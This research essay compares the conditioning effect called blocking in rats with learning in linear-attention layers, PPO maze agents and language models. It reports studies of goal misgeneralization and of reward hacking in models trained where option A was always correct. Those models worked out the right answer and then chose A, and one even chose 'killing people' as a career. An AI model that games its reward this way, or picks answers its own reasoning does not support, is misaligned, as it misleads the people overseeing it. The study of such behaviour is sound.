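*The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 attempts to produce blocking in mice and rats. The researchers wanted a dependable procedure for studying what happens in the brain during blocking and had not set out to challenge the effect, which several of them had obtained before. The 15 experiments were every animal study of blocking that the senior researcher had run or supervised since 2004, except two early failures with missing records, so nobody had picked out the failures.

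In each experiment, one group first learned that cue A predicted food or shock, while the other learned this about a different cue, B. Both groups then received A together with a new cue, X, before the same outcome, and the researchers tested their response to X alone. None of the experiments found a significant difference in the direction of blocking. The combined results were nearly eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

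In their last experiment, Maes and colleagues repeated a published study as closely as possible. They registered the plan in advance and used 60 rats, which gave them a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the published size. They found no sign of blocking. However, the comparison rats hardly responded to X either, so there was little room for blocking to reduce the response further. The rats did learn about X when it later came before food on its own, which suggests that the other cue had overshadowed it in both groups. Leaving out this experiment and two others with the same problem barely changed the combined result.

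When Maes and colleagues included 11 blocking effects from their own earlier publications, the odds in favor of a real effect rose to more than 100 to 1. They conclude that blocking is real but depends on conditions nobody has properly identified, and that journals may have made it look more reliable than it is because researchers seldom publish failures.

They also criticize the comparison groups in many of the successful studies, including Kamin's. His main comparison rats had no training before the trials with both signals, so they had received fewer shocks. The pretrained rats might have learned less about the light because they had become used to shock. Kamin's reports contain a partial answer. Earlier training with the noise did not slow later learning about the light when the light appeared alone, although getting used to shock should have slowed that learning too.

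Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the 15 experiments, A and X were both sounds. Several newer theories hold that animals tend to perceive two similar cues as a single whole. A rat that has learned about a tone may then treat the tone and a clicker together as something partly new. The outcome is again somewhat surprising, so the rat can learn about the combination and carry some of this over to the clicker. Soto's simulations with three such theories predicted weaker blocking for cues perceived by the same sense, and none in the extreme case.

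Three of the remaining five experiments were the ones in which the animals hardly responded to X. The other two used mice, and Soto thought two failures were unremarkable given the many published successes. In both mouse experiments, X was a tone and A was a light, and tones may be more salient to mice. He conceded in a footnote that, as far as he knew, nobody had directly tested the prediction about modality.

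Maes, Krypotos and colleagues rejected most of this in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. Other researchers, and some of the team themselves, had obtained blocking with two sounds, so using two sounds does not make it impossible. The theories predict a complete absence of blocking only if animals treat the combination as a whole to an extreme degree, and they do not predict when animals will do so. Two of the three theories also imply that the response to A should weaken when X is added. None of the five two-sound experiments that recorded responses during training showed a significant drop.

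Maes and colleagues also estimated that each experiment had at least a 70 per cent chance of success, so the probability of ten failures in a row was below 0.01 per cent. But they took the size of the effect from published successes. If researchers tend to publish only their successes, as the paper itself argues, the true effect is smaller and failures are more likely than this calculation assumes. Maes and colleagues accept that differences in salience may explain some of the results.

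Soto's explanation is plausible but depends on an assumption that the training records do not support well. Neither side can say in advance which procedure will produce blocking. The effect is therefore good evidence that animals can learn less about a redundant cue, but we cannot use it to predict reliably whether another learner will do the same, or by how much. For an AI system, the learning rule is a better starting point for that prediction.

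### Blocking in linear-attention layers

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows how much depends on that rule. Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier tokens (words or parts of words) when it processes the current one. Standard softmax attention keeps a record of every earlier token and looks up the relevant ones. Linear attention instead keeps its memory in a fixed-size table of numbers, S, and updates it as each token arrives. The token supplies a key, k, which works like a cue, and a value, v, which works like an outcome.

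The simplest update stores whatever occurs together:

S ← S + kᵀv

A layer called DeltaNet first checks what the memory already predicts from the key, which is kS, and stores only a share β of the difference:

S ← S + β × kᵀ(v − kS)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, except that β replaces the product of the two learning rates and the outcome can have many components.

Qiao gave both rules Kamin's design. In the comparison condition, a third, irrelevant cue took the place of the noise in the first phase. He measured blocking as 1 minus the response to the added cue in the blocked condition divided by the response in the comparison condition, so 0 means no blocking and 1 means complete blocking. For DeltaNet, the result is exactly

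blocking = 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

where n is the number of trials in the first phase. With β = 0.3 and eight trials, 0.7⁸ = 0.058 of the error is left and blocking is 0.942. The number of trials in the second phase makes no difference. The calculation for Kamin's rats has the same form: with a rate of 0.2 and 16 trials, blocking is 0.97, which is why the light ended at 1.4 instead of 49.2.

Under the simple rule, each trial with both cues adds one unit to the added cue's association, regardless of what the memory already holds. After eight such trials, the association is eight units in both conditions, so blocking is exactly 0. Given the same sequence of cues and outcomes, one layer can therefore show almost complete blocking while another shows none.

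Smaller changes to the rule also affect blocking. Gated DeltaNet, which the language model Qwen3-Next uses in some of its layers, also lets old associations fade. If the memory keeps 90 per cent of its contents at each step, blocking is 0.71 after one trial with both cues but only 0.16 after 16 trials. As the first cue's association fades, the error returns, so the added cue can gain an association of its own.

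Two rules can also both produce blocking but differ in other cases. Suppose cues A and B first appear together before an outcome, and A then appears before it alone. DeltaNet leaves B's strength at 0.5 because B's memory entry doesn't change while B is absent. A layer called MesaNet computes the best fit to all its inputs so far. Because A alone accounts for every outcome, B's strength falls from 0.5 to almost 0. Ordinary blocking is therefore not enough to show that a system follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

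All these figures come from applying the rules directly to artificial cues. Qiao then trained small models, with one or two attention layers, to recall which value was paired with each key. The training sequences contained 4 to 16 pairs and never included a blocking design.

Qiao tested the blocked cue together with another cue that had been paired with a different outcome. The model's answer should follow the other cue if it has learned nothing about the blocked one, and should be a mixture if it has learned about both. Blocking in one-layer models was 0.259 for DeltaNet, 0.020 for the simple rule and 0.006 for softmax attention. Two-layer versions of DeltaNet and the simple rule gave similar results. Blocking in DeltaNet also grew as the number of first-phase trials rose from one to four, as it did in Kamin's rats, but hardly changed in the other models.

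Blocking was weaker in the trained DeltaNet models than the formula predicts. At the rates these models used, the formula predicts blocking of about 0.96. Measured blocking averaged 0.47 within the attention layer, and only 0.08 when the model's output was compared directly with the correct value. Most of the drop inside the layer came from how the model represented two cues presented together. The formula assumes that the key for the pair is the sum of the two separate keys, but this was only partly true in the trained models, and the separate keys also overlapped.

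Soto attributed missing blocking in rats to a similar cause. The results from the layers don't prove him right about rats, but they show that his explanation works in a learner whose rule is known. Qiao applied the DeltaNet rule to artificial cues. As Qiao made the cues more alike and the pair more like a single unit, blocking fell steadily, to about 0.10 in the most extreme case, but never disappeared. If rats follow a similar rule, an experiment with 20 animals could easily miss an effect of that size.

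All of this concerns memory within a prompt. The table S fills up as the model reads one sequence, while its trained weights stay fixed. The model receives no reward and does not acquire a goal. The trained models were also tiny, and Qiao has not tested large language models that combine linear and softmax layers. His results explain how a model could disregard a redundant cue in its prompt without reasoning about it, but they do not show whether a model that already earns reward by following one cue will fail to learn about another. Testing that requires a system whose weights change with reward, such as a maze agent trained on one goal and then on another.

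## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

An agent whose weights change with reward can carry a preference from one training goal into the next. The most direct evidence of how this happens comes from maze experiments published in May 2026, along with latent policy gradients, a method for predicting their results. Researchers trained agents to reach one kind of object, often retrained them to reach another, and then offered them pairs of objects they had never had to choose between.

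### The mazes and the choice tests

The researchers trained 298 agents with PPO, the policy-gradient method that Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun. Each agent saw an eight-by-eight maze as a picture and was rewarded for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The walls, the object's position and the agent's starting square were random, so no location predicted the reward. Some agents trained in a single stage. Others kept their weights for a second stage, usually with a new goal that might share a colour or a shape with the old one.

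Each training goal paired a colour (black, red or blue) with a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring), so colour and shape were confounded. An agent rewarded for reaching red crosses could have learned to seek anything red, any cross, or only red crosses.

The tests added the color green and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. The researchers put each pair in mazes and recorded how often the agent reached one object, the other or neither.

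The researchers summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. If an agent picks one object ten times as often as another, their scores differ by 400 points. They treated reaching neither object as another option with a score of zero, so a positive score means that the agent is more likely to reach the object than to fail to reach it. The score of a feature, such as red, is the average score of all objects with that feature.

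A single score per object described each agent's preferences well. When the researchers calculated an agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent with circular preferences, or one that followed colour in some pairs and shape in others for no consistent reason, would have been much harder to predict. This is evidence that the agents had something like a ranking of goals rather than a separate habit for each situation.

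### Which features the agents came to value

Shape usually had more influence than colour, and the cross had the most. Black had the least, probably because the maze walls were also black. Agents trained on black objects mostly went for objects of the same shape.

Langosco and colleagues' maze agents had tended to follow colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the networks and pictures were different. Yellow appears in two colour grids, whereas red and blue each appear in only one, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the preference for the gem to which of yellow's two grids an agent relied on.

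The agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. One agent learned first to reach a blue diamond and then, in the second stage, to reach a cross. It came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the cross. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents. If the designers had wanted the retrained agent to seek only crosses, its continued pursuit of blue diamonds would be goal misgeneralization, because the reward was correct in both stages.

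When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and its preference for the new feature grew less. For example, an agent first learned to reach a red object of another shape and was then retrained on a red cross. Its preference for red increased, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than in an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Across all agents whose goals shared a feature, the new feature ended up with a much lower score than in agents whose two goals shared no feature.

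The order of the stages also mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents often valued a shape much less if it belonged to the second goal than if it belonged to the first. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

The training records suggest why a new feature gains so little influence over an agent's behavior. When the goal changed, the agent's reward often dropped and then recovered quickly. For some pairs of goals it did not drop at all, because the new object had a feature that the agent already pursued. An agent that already heads for anything red will reach a red cross without having learned anything about crosses. Because its policy already succeeds, further training changes it little, as in gradient starvation.

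### Latent policy gradients

The researchers tried to predict an agent's preferences from its list of training goals alone. Their model replaces each network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, called latent values, and simulates how training would change those values.

The first step is to calculate how much the agent values an object:

v = φ · S w

Here φ is a list of ten ones and zeros that records which of the four colours and six shapes the object has. The saliency matrix S determines how fast the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the value of another. If S has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, learning about one feature doesn't affect the others, and the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of the cross.

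The model then turns the value into the probability that the agent reaches the object when it is alone in the maze:

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training raises this probability, with a small bonus for staying unpredictable. The size of the bonus is τ. Without it, v would keep growing forever. Working out the gradient gives the change in the latent values at each step:

Δw ∝ (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The last factor is a fixed direction that depends only on the features of the current goal. The middle factor affects how fast the latent values move but not where they stop. They stop when the first factor reaches zero, at v = 1/τ. The researchers' fitted τ was about 0.70, so the target value is about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81 per cent of the time.

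The latent values can be treated as a point in ten-dimensional space. All the points at which the current goal has exactly the target value form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions. Training moves the point straight to the nearest place on that hyperplane, an operation called projection. A second stage then projects the point from there onto the hyperplane of the new goal. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) describes the same geometry in linear models that learn one task after another. There it matches the Kaczmarz method, which solves a set of equations by projecting onto each in turn.

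### A worked example with three features

Suppose features A, B and C are equally salient, training some features doesn't change the values of the others, all values start at zero, and the target for the goal's total value is 100. In the first stage, the goal has A and C, which split the gain equally and end at 50 each. In the second stage, the goal has A and B. A already contributes 50, so A and B split the remaining 50 and gain 25 each.

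| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A with C, then A with B | 75 | 25 | 50 |

The second row contains all three main findings. The old feature C keeps its value, the shared feature A grows stronger, and the new feature B gets half what it would have gained without the first stage.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the same figures if each stage runs until learning stops. If each cue gains 0.2 times the shared prediction error on every trial, and A and C have each reached 50, the first trial with A and B has an error of 50, so A and B each gain 10. The error then falls to 30 and they each gain 6, then to 18 and they each gain 3.6. A and B each gain 25 in total. C does not change because it is absent.

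The model agrees with the standard rule because the factor 1 − τv equals τ(1/τ − v), a prediction error in which 1/τ replaces λ and v is the sum of the values of all the features present. When S is diagonal, the square of each feature's entry serves as its salience. The model keeps these saliences fixed throughout training, as does the standard rule as Fixman and colleagues describe it. It differs from the rule only in the speed of learning and in the spillover between features.

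A version of the model without that spillover fitted the agents clearly worse, though still much better than chance. In the fitted matrix, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which no agent saw in training, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings. Animals also respond to cues that resemble the one they learned about, but with the basic Rescorla-Wagner rule the researcher has to specify which parts two cues share, whereas the saliency matrix estimates this from behaviour.

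One can use the fitted matrix to see how large the effects would be for real objects. On its scale, the learning rate is 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for pluses and 4.5 for red. The figures below are percentages of the target value, assuming that all values start at zero and each stage runs to the end. (The researchers' own simulations start slightly below zero and run for 100 steps.)

| Training | Red | Cross | Plus |
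|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33 | 67 | −3 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 66 | 34 | 54 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 63 | 59 | 37 |

The cross is nearly twice as salient as red, but earlier training on a red plus halves the cross's value. Reversing the training order raises that value back to 59.

Some agents trained with a distractor in the maze, a second object that was not the goal. For these agents, the model lowers the values of the distractor's features while raising those of the goal's. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor a red plus, the two changes to red's value partly cancel. When an agent reaches the goal, the distractor and neither a third of the time each, and all features are equally salient, the cross's value rises twice as fast as red's, and the plus's value falls. Once the agent always reaches one of the two objects, red's value stops rising while the cross's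 continues to rise. This resembles Wagner's relative validity experiment, in which animals responded less to a light when the tones presented with it were better predictors of the outcome.

### How well the model predicts the agents

The model uses one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It used only an agent's training goals to predict which object the agent preferred, and was right in 88 per cent of the pairs that were not near-ties. The Elo scores, which were based on each agent's own choices, achieved 90 per cent. The 88 per cent is for agents whose choices had helped to fit the model.

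A harder test was to fit the model only to agents with one stage of training and then predict the behaviour of agents with two, so that the estimates of salience did not come from the behaviour being predicted. The table shows the average errors of the model, two simpler versions of it, and guessing. Errors are measured as KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
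|---|---|---|
| Stages in order | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both stages at once | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse, so early goals have a lasting influence. Ignoring the order of the stages made hardly any difference in the first test and only a modest one in the second. This weakens the case for describing the results as blocking, because blocking depends on which cue came first.

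### Whether this is blocking

The researchers point out that their model resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule and predicts blocking and overshadowing. Their experiment differs from Kamin's, however, because his rats first learned about the noise alone, so the noise already predicted the shock almost perfectly when the new cue arrived. The agents could not learn about a colour without a shape. In the worked example, A has only half the target value at the end of the first stage because it shared the credit with C. If the agent could have learned about A alone, A would have reached 100 and B would have gained nothing.

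Training on a black object comes closest to training on a single cue, because the agents learned so little about black. Under the same assumptions as before, the fitted matrix predicts that an agent trained on a black cross and then on a red cross would give red only 5 per cent of the target value, compared with 33 per cent for an agent trained on the red cross alone. This drop is much larger than the halving in the first example, so testing this pair would be a better test of the idea than averaging over all pairs of goals.

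The small advantage from including training order in the model is less damaging than it looks, because a comparison over all the agents is bound to make order look unimportant. If the agent in the worked example had trained on both goals together until each reached the target, A would have ended at 67, and B and C at 33 each. So B falls from 50 to 33 because A earns credit in both goals, and training on the goals in order lowers it only a little further, to 25. The two models also make identical predictions for agents with one stage and, if there is no spillover, for agents whose two goals share nothing.

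Most of B's loss in this example is therefore cue competition that doesn't require training in sequence. The difference between B and C points to blocking in particular. Training on the goals in sequence leaves C at 50 and B at 25, whereas training on both at once leaves them equal. The agents showed such a difference when their goals shared a feature, so blocking probably accounts for part of the result, but there are no control groups to isolate it.

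Each sequence of goals was also run only once, with one random seed. Changing only the seed could reverse the preferences of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, and one that they had trained to reach white lines had an unusually strong preference for purple ones. The agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds could therefore have done so by chance. The averages are more reliable because each combines many agents with different goals, so chance would have to favour the same kind of feature repeatedly. But they do not show how much an individual agent's preferences would change if the training were repeated.

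In the second stage of the worked example, A and B gain exactly 25 each, although only A was trained earlier, because the Rescorla-Wagner rule always gives equally salient cues equal changes when they appear together. Rescorla (2001), in *Unequal associative changes when excitors and neutral stimuli are conditioned in compound*, tested this in four experiments that combined a cue already trained with food and a neutral one, and found that the two changed by different amounts. So even if the maze agents follow the rule closely, rats and pigeons may not divide the credit in the same way.

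The model also does not show that the network itself follows the equation. PPO adjusted millions of weights, and researchers fitted the ten latent values to the agents' choices afterwards, as a summary. By the grades of correspondence set out at the beginning, the maze results are a good case of the same change in training having a similar effect on both learners. They would be a case of a shared update rule only if someone found quantities inside the network that changed as the latent values do.

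### Loss of plasticity as a rival explanation

A network trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. An agent in its second stage of training might then learn little about crosses because its ability to learn has declined, regardless of what it has already learned about red.

The effect can be severe in agents trained with PPO. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024) trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode.

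Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the problem in small mazes much like the ones here. Their agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones. In one condition, the agents got 100 new mazes in each round of training. Although the new mazes were of exactly the same kind as the old ones, agents that kept their weights did worse than agents that started each round with reset weights. The decline coincided with larger weights and more "dead" units, which are artificial neurons that no longer respond to any input.

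Nobody has established what causes loss of plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that many proposed causes have counterexamples. They link it to a loss of randomness in the agent's actions, but their proofs are for robots that choose from a continuous range of movements, whereas the maze agents choose between four directions. Another possible cause is primacy bias, in which a network learns too much from its earliest experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this bias to a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the network trains on repeatedly, so it uses early events more than later ones. PPO has no such store and learns only from recent experience, so that version of the explanation does not apply to the maze agents.

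A general decline in learning could explain why an agent retrained on a red cross values crosses less than one trained on it from the start, since only the retrained agent had been through an earlier stage. It could also help to explain why early preferences survive. It fits less well with the other comparison, in which all the agents had two stages and differed in whether the two goals shared a feature. A general decline should weaken learning about the cross in both cases, but the cross gained much more when the first goal had nothing in common with the second. A general decline also doesn't explain why the shared feature became stronger, and reward recovered quickly after the goal changed, which suggests that most agents could still learn.

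The first goal might affect plasticity more selectively. An agent that has to abandon its old goal makes many mistakes, and relearning may activate parts of the network that stay inactive in an agent with a familiar feature. This effect would be hard to distinguish from blocking based on preferences alone. Juliani and Ash's comparison with a reset network would not separate the two either, because resetting the weights both restores the ability to learn and erases the old preference for red.

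## Language models trained where the right answer is always option A

Unlike the maze agents, which knew nothing about crosses or the colour red when training began, a language model can often do a task before reinforcement learning starts. If it learns as Kamin's rats did, it should be slow to pick up a shortcut that adds nothing to its reward. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the correct answer was always option A. Every label was correct, but solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward, so the training was confounded in the same way as CoinRun.

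### Three stages of training

The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Another language model wrote three wrong options for each problem, based on common mistakes in solving it. The resulting dataset had 1,266 training questions and 135 test questions. The training set had two versions, identical except that one shuffled the correct answer among the four positions and the other always put it at A.

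Mishra and colleagues used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with three random seeds. The models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training gave one reward for using the required format and another for giving the correct letter, but none for the quality of the reasoning.

In the first stage of training, the models answered with only a letter. In the second they gave the letter and then their reasoning, and in the third they reasoned before giving the letter. The final test used the third format, with the position of the correct answer shuffled.

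After training on shuffled answers, Llama 3.1 8B got 82 per cent of the test questions right and chose A 26 per cent of the time. After option-A training, it got 31 per cent right and chose A 94 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5 1.5B got 67 per cent right and chose A 33 per cent of the time after training on shuffled answers, compared with 26 per cent and 99 per cent after option-A training. With 135 questions, chance can shift a score by about eight points either way, far less than these differences.

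The larger Qwen2.5 models, 7B and 14B, kept high accuracy and showed little preference for A, despite having the same training and reward. In the models that did come to prefer A, the preference appeared during training, often quickly, though the timing varied between models and seeds.

If A is the correct answer to a quarter of the questions, a model that chooses A 94 per cent of the time, as Llama did, can get at most 31 per cent right, which is the 25 per cent where A is correct plus the 6 per cent where it chose another letter. Llama got 31 per cent right, so when it chose another letter, it was nearly always correct.

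### The right number and the wrong letter

One test question asked how much more one carton of juice costs than another. After training on questions where the right answer was always option A, Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out the prices as 11 and 9 dollars and the difference as 2 dollars, which was option D. It then chose option A, 3 dollars.

Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. A program checked for answers where the last number in the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong. A second language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table shows the share of all test answers that each method counted as decoupled, averaged over seeds.

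| Model | Program, shuffled training | Program, option-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, option-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 22.0% |
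| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

A low figure can mean that a model resisted the shortcut, as Qwen2.5 14B did, or that it could not do the arithmetic well to begin with, which is probably the case for Llama 3.2 1B. The judge also seems to overcount decoupling, since it found it in 14 per cent of Llama 3.2 1B's answers after ordinary training. But both methods found large increases in Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

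This is good evidence of goal misgeneralization because the model keeps its capability while its choice follows something that was correlated with reward in training. The model writes out the correct answer and then picks a different one, whereas in CoinRun, experimenters had to infer from the agent's movements that it could still have reached the coin.

However, Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning probably deteriorated too. The model got 69 per cent of the questions wrong, and the judge found correct reasoning in only about two fifths of those answers. A model that solves 82 per cent of such problems after ordinary training should have done better. The decline is not surprising, because a correct calculation earned no more reward than a wrong one.

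Mishra and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who put the pattern in the prompt instead of the training. The prompt contained worked examples whose answer was always A. Models often chose A for a new question too, and produced reasoning that justified it. In Mishra's study, by contrast, the reasoning often stayed correct and had no effect on the choice.

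### Did competence protect the models?

Blocking suggests that a model that already solves the problems should learn little about position, because the reward is seldom unexpected. The models that were most accurate before option-A training should therefore have been the least likely to start choosing A regardless of content.

The Qwen2.5 family fits this prediction, since the two largest models resisted and the 1.5B and 3B models did not. Llama 3.1 8B does not fit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested it and Qwen2.5 7B, without further training, on the original GSM8K, which has no answer options. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama solved 85 per cent of the problems and Qwen 90 per cent. This five-point gap seems too small to explain why Llama came to choose A almost every time and Qwen did not. Mishra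 and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's accuracy beforehand does not indicate how susceptible it is.

One reason may be that GRPO protects competent models less than the Rescorla-Wagner rule would. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p. In a large group of answers, the total advantage of the correct ones, divided by the group size, is p(1 − p) before GRPO divides by the standard deviation and √(p(1 − p)) afterwards.

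| Accuracy | Before division | After division |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 85% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.22 |

In option-A training every correct answer is also an A, so this advantage strengthens whatever led the model to choose A. With the division, a model with 95 per cent accuracy gets nearly half the push that a model with 40 per cent gets, compared with a fifth without it. As accuracy rises, the push reaches zero only when the model is right every time.

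The accuracies of 85 and 90 per cent were also measured in the wrong format. In the first stage of option-A training, the models could not reason before answering. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 9 per cent of the problems and Qwen2.5 7B 20 per cent. With different prompts, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports 20 per cent for Llama without reasoning and 86 per cent with it. Multiple-choice questions are easier because a model can guess. If Llama knew 9 to 20 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest, it would get 32 to 40 per cent right.

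Llama was probably wrong more often than right when option-A training began, so it still had a lot of reward to gain. Position was also a much easier cue to use than the solution. The model could exploit position just by making one letter more likely, whatever the question, but solving the problem took several steps of arithmetic without writing anything down. The second stage didn't help, because the letter still came before the reasoning.

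Llama is therefore a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because the blocking prediction applies only to a learner that already earns the reward. But the format does not explain why Qwen2.5 7B resisted. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's test, Qwen's accuracy without reasoning is about twice Llama's but still low.

Blocking may have worked in the opposite direction. By the third stage, a susceptible model was already earning nearly all the available reward by choosing A. Its reasoning was then like the light that Kamin added to a noise his rats already feared. The reasoning could have guided the choice, but hardly any error remained from which the model could learn to use it. That would explain why a model works out the right number and then ignores it. Mishra and colleagues did not train the comparison group needed to test this, which would reason before answering from the first step,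 with every correct answer still at A. If those models kept following their reasoning, the order of the stages would explain why the susceptible models ignored theirs.

### The habit on unrelated questions

Mishra and colleagues also tested the models on 50 biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A for 24 to 32 per cent of them after shuffled training, depending on the seed, and for 72 to 80 per cent after option-A training. In one run of Qwen2.5 3B, the share rose from 34 to 82 per cent. Each question accounts for two percentage points, so only large differences like these mean much.

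They then asked the models to choose between two careers, "earning money by killing people" and earning it through honest work. With killing as option A, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose it in 4 per cent of 50 samples after shuffled training and in 84 per cent after option-A training. When the options were swapped, it never chose killing. The model had learned to prefer option A regardless of its content. Qwen2.5 3B chose killing in 26 per cent of samples when it was option A, and most of the larger models almost never did. Because the test repeated a single question, it shows that the habit can extend to a harmful choice in one model, but not how often it would cause harm.

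### Extinction and renewal in animals

A developer who notices such a habit can train the model further without the confound, but animal experiments give reason to doubt that this erases what the model learned.

When reward stops following a response, the response declines, which psychologists call extinction. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Bouton (2002) concludes that the animal keeps what it first learned and adds a second lesson, which depends more on the context in which the animal learned it. He reviews a large body of evidence against the Rescorla-Wagner rule's account of extinction as unlearning, in which the cue's associative strength returns to its starting value. An extinguished response can return when time passes, when the animal meets the reward or shock again without the cue, or when the surroundings change, which is called renewal.

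Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained rats to press a lever for food in one chamber. They then stopped giving food, either in the same chamber or in one with a different smell and floor, until the rats pressed much less. Finally, they tested each rat in both chambers, still without food.

Psychologists label such designs with three letters, for the contexts of training, extinction and testing. Rats in the ABA group, which returned to the original chamber for testing, pressed more than ten times as much there as in the extinction chamber. Rats in the AAB group, which had training and extinction in one chamber and then moved to another, pressed 67 per cent more in the new one. All 32 rats showed this renewal of pressing. In a second AAB experiment, tripling the amount of extinction reduced pressing overall but did not detectably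 weaken renewal.

AAB renewal is less reliable than ABA renewal. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* reports clear ABA renewal but no AAB renewal in rats that had learned to expect alcohol or sugar, so leaving the place where extinction occurred does not always bring the response back.

A habit of choosing one position can also return after extinction. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave six rats a row of five levers and rewarded only presses on the middle one. During extinction in another chamber, the rats pressed less and spread their presses more widely. Back in the first chamber, most of them returned to something like their original pattern. The effect was small and brief, as pressing reached at most a quarter of its earlier rate in the first session and had nearly stopped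 after two sessions.

Retraining a language model differs from extinction because the model can still earn reward by answering correctly. Counterconditioning, in which a tone that once signalled shock comes to signal food, is a closer match. Bouton reports that renewal also occurs after counterconditioning. Rats that learned about the shock in one place and the food in another became afraid again when they returned to the first.

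### After 200 steps of shuffled training

Mishra and colleagues gave the option-A models 200 more GRPO steps with the correct answers shuffled. Qwen2.5 3B recovered well on the mathematics test, where its decoupling rate according to the judge fell from 66 per cent to less than 1. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 29 to 11 per cent, still well above the 2 per cent for the model trained only on shuffled answers. Qwen2.5 1.5B's rate fell from 43 to 25 per cent, with large differences between seeds.

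The habit persisted more on unrelated questions. Two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A for about 84 per cent of the MMLU questions, no less often than before the extra training. Two Llama 3.2 3B runs chose A for 76 and 72 per cent. On the career question, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose killing in 70 per cent of samples, down from 84, a difference that could be due to chance.

This resembles AAB renewal, because the models learned and unlearned the habit on mathematics questions and then showed it on other kinds of questions. In Bouton's terms, the original learning generalized to new contexts more readily than the unlearning did.

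However, a response can return only if it has first disappeared, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has the most striking figures, had not lost the habit even in mathematics. The program still counted 18 per cent of its answers there as decoupled, so its behaviour on MMLU may simply be a habit that 200 steps had not removed. Llama 3.2 3B is a better candidate because its rate by the same measure had fallen to 0.7 per cent, although a low rate does not prove that the model had lost its preference for A.

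The MMLU questions also differ from the training questions in subject and perhaps in difficulty. A model might follow its reasoning when it is confident and choose A when it is not, in which case it would choose A more often on harder questions in any context. A proper test of the effect of context would keep the questions the same and change only the context, such as the instructions or layout.

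A test of renewal would also need a control group. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes the standard design, in which one group learns in context A, undergoes extinction in context B and returns to A, while a control group stays in the same context throughout. Mishra and colleagues used the same kind of question and the same format for both option-A training and recovery, so there was no earlier context to return to.

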